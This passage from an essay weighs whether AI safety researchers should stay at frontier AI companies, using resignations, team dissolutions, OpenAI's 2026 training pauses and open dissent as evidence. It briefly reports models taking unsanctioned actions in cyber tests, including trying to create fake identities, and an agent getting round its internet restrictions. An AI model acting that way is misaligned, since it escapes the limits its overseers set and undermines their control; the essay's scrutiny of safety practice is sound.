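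The argument that a careful company should lead the race gives a researcher a reason to stay only if her company is more careful than the one that would replace it. Her work must also reduce the risk by helping her company lead more than it increases the risk by speeding up the race. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 8 percent if the careful company leads and 10 percent if a rival does. If her work makes the careful company one percentage point more likely to lead, she lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points (0.01 × 2). If her work also intensifies competition enough to add 0.05 points whichever company leads, she raises the risk by 0.03 points overall.

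The evidence that one company is more careful than another is mixed. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although he expected pressure to race would force it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Anthropic dropped a unilateral safety commitment in February 2026. In August OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI may have had worse problems to fix, so its pause doesn't show that it is more careful. Still, an employee of either company could find grounds to think the other reckless. Coxon also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. American physicists had similarly assumed the worst about a Soviet programme they knew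 little about.

Anthropic's history fits both sides of the argument. Its founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and presented the new company as the more responsible one, and the two now compete intensely (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have had a longer lead and felt freer to slow down. Or it might have gone just as fast, with fewer people anywhere working on safety.

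A researcher who stays so that her company will lead shares part of its purpose, which increases her share of any wrong. This argument for staying is also strongest for people like Coxon, who make the models more powerful and whose work adds most to the danger.

### Someone less concerned would fill the post

Coxon asked researchers at AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Inevitability alone is no reason to stay, but a researcher who leaves might be replaced by someone less worried, who would test less thoroughly or give in to pressure sooner.

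Two sources give some evidence of how worried a successor would be. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. Marks says that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If so, a company that had to replace a senior safety researcher would probably choose among people who were already worried. But the successor might still be less willing to object, and nobody has surveyed that.

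The best test is what happened when safety staff left. At OpenAI, some of their teams disappeared. The Next Web reports that the company announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of its computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

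A researcher could take this as a strong reason to stay, because she might not be replaced. But the teams may have been losing influence before their leaders resigned. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, while its leader, Joshua Achiam, was still at the company. He became "chief futurist" and has since left.

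OpenAI later decided to merge safety into its research organisation, and argued that this would give safety staff a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That could be true, since a separate team is easy to ignore. Outsiders could check this if they knew how often safety staff had delayed a launch before and after the merger.

### The research needs access to the company's models

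Some safety work requires access to a company's systems. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026. In his parting letter, which Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* quotes, he listed his achievements there as studying why models flatter their users, developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and putting those defences into production. An academic might have designed the same defences but could not have put them into production.

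OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a more ambitious version of the argument, that researchers will need more powerful AI to make later systems safe. If he is right, a safety researcher has to work with the newest models before anyone else can use them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which outsiders could hardly have studied without access to the models.

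Outsiders can still do a good deal. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, but it could investigate because OpenAI had brought it in. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, ABC News reported. Outside research may therefore depend on insiders willing to help.

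A researcher should also ask whether her own project needs this access, and how much later a colleague would have done the same work. If the delay would have been six months, staying gains six months of protection. That could matter a lot for a defence against bioterrorism and very little for a study that nobody acts on.

How much a safety researcher's work adds to the danger depends on what the company would have done without it. If Anthropic would have released the same model with weaker defences, Sharma's work only protected people. If it would have held the model back, his work helped it sell the model and pay for the next one. Only the executives could know which is true, and even they may not be sure. Sharma had good evidence that his research was useful, but he still left, warning that "the world is in peril".

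### Being there when a critical decision comes

In a September 2026 blog post, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He did not give this as his reason for staying, but it suggests one. If companies must soon decide whether to slow down, a researcher may want to stay to take part in that decision.

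Of the four reasons, this one leads most easily into the effectiveness trap. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that safety researchers used to say they could improve OpenAI from the inside and did not want to ruin the goodwill. It concludes that they no longer have that option.

Most researchers will not be present when the leadership makes these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's written rules on dangerous abilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. A researcher who relies on that group should find out how often the leadership has rejected its advice. She also needs to decide what she would do if the leadership rejected advice on something important, since her presence achieves nothing unless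 she is ready to object or leave.

### What caused OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence so far about whether insiders can slow a company down comes from the summer of 2026. On 28 July, staff at AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatures, and its main request was for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

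The letter was hardly a staff revolt, since Pachocki signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signers directed their main request to a government and accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. The letter may make it harder for executives to dismiss the idea of a slowdown later, but it is weak evidence that staff had pushed them into anything.

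Within three weeks OpenAI had slowed down on its own. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and accepted monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checks. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

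OpenAI did not mention pressure from staff, but few companies would. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acted partly in response to the growing concern that produced the July letter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Both claims are plausible, since several senior safety staff had just left, but the break-in and the tests explain the timing better.

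Insiders probably had more influence through the rules. Most of the framework dated from 2023, and somebody had to write its thresholds and design the tests that Astra triggered. A researcher who did that work in 2023 and then resigned would still have helped slow Astra three years later. This is a good argument for having worked at the company, but a weaker one for staying until the critical moment.

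OpenAI also admits that before the break-in it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. If safety staff had asked for this earlier and their managers had refused, the accident led to a change that the staff had failed to win by argument, much as the Tet offensive changed policy after George Ball's arguments had failed. If nobody had asked, the staff had missed the problem too. Dated internal requests would show whether staff had asked, but the public hasn't seen any.

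OpenAI did not slow down for long. It told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, because an agent had got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The two pauses suggest that OpenAI will stop for a while when something has visibly gone wrong, but we can't infer from them whether a researcher's warning beforehand would be enough to make it stop.

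### Open dissent from people who stay

Hubinger and Marks took a third course by warning the public while they kept their jobs. Their warnings made Coxon's resignation more credible, because the public heard from his former colleagues that much of what he said was true. By contrast, when Joe Kent resigned over the war with Iran, officials contradicted him and voters could not tell who was right.

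More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives comparison figures of 6.1 million views for Leike's similar post in 2024 and about a million for Sharma's. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and politicians in Britain proposed a treaty and a ban. The confirmations from inside may have helped, but so did the timing. By September most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, and Lichtenberg warns that a message can spread mainly because it is already spreading. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, so his response is not evidence of what Coxon achieved.

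People are unlikely to mistake an open dissenter for a contented employee, the way Reck mistook Moltke for a supporter of Hitler, but they may find her choice to stay harder to understand. The writer Cal Newport found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation, as he wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Some readers may conclude that the danger is real, and others that nobody who believed in it would keep working at the company.

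Executives can also agree with this kind of dissent without changing course. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. He may have been sincere, and an executive who shares his staff's fears is easier to persuade. But Hubinger and Marks described a general danger that their chief executive also acknowledges. Their freedom to do so is weak evidence of what would happen if they publicly opposed the release of a particular model.

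The disputed dismissals at OpenAI involved specific information and a specific investigation, and the three researchers feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A researcher who dissents openly should therefore expect more protection for saying that AI is dangerous than for describing her company's recent mistakes.

### Whether the work does more harm than good

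Some critics think safety researchers make matters worse by working at these companies at all. In their view, the researchers give a dangerous project respectability, make its products easier to sell and attract idealistic recruits who would otherwise stay away. Coxon makes a narrower criticism. According to The Next Web, he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

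Defenders can point to work that has changed what companies do, such as Sharma's defences and OpenAI's new monitoring, and can argue that the companies would carry on even if every safety researcher left. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised the August pause as a possible guide for the future. If a company can learn to pause when its safeguards fall behind, it needs people who can tell when that has happened.

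The defenders and critics are often talking about different harms. The defenders' evidence is strongest for present dangers that researchers can find and fix, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon or breaks into another company's servers. The critics are most worried about superintelligence, for which Hubinger concedes that his company has no plan. A researcher who works on present misuse can therefore defend her job without claiming to have made superintelligence safer, but one who stays because of superintelligence has much less evidence and has to rely on a forecast that her research will be ready in time.

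Critics also need to show that the companies would be slower, or governments stricter, if safety researchers had stayed away. Some left OpenAI in 2024, and the company still went on to build Astra, which is some evidence against the critics. But nobody has tried what the critics propose, because those researchers did not all leave at once and many safety staff remained elsewhere.

The historical cases help less here than with the other questions. Most of those officials opposed a policy that was already hurting people, whereas many safety researchers want the technology and fear an event that may never happen. The physicists are the closest parallel, but no nuclear war followed, so we can't tell whether Bethe's staying or Rotblat's leaving was the better way to prevent one.

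History is also a poor guide to what a joint resignation would achieve. The Justice Department's leaders could block Trump's plan in 2021 because he had no other Justice Department to turn to. If the safety staff or even the leading engineers of one AI company walked out, its rivals would carry on. Staff at several companies would have to jointly threaten to stop work, and the July letter shows that they can agree on a text. But the signers did not have to risk their jobs for it, and in a joint stoppage they would have to defy their own chief executives, among others.
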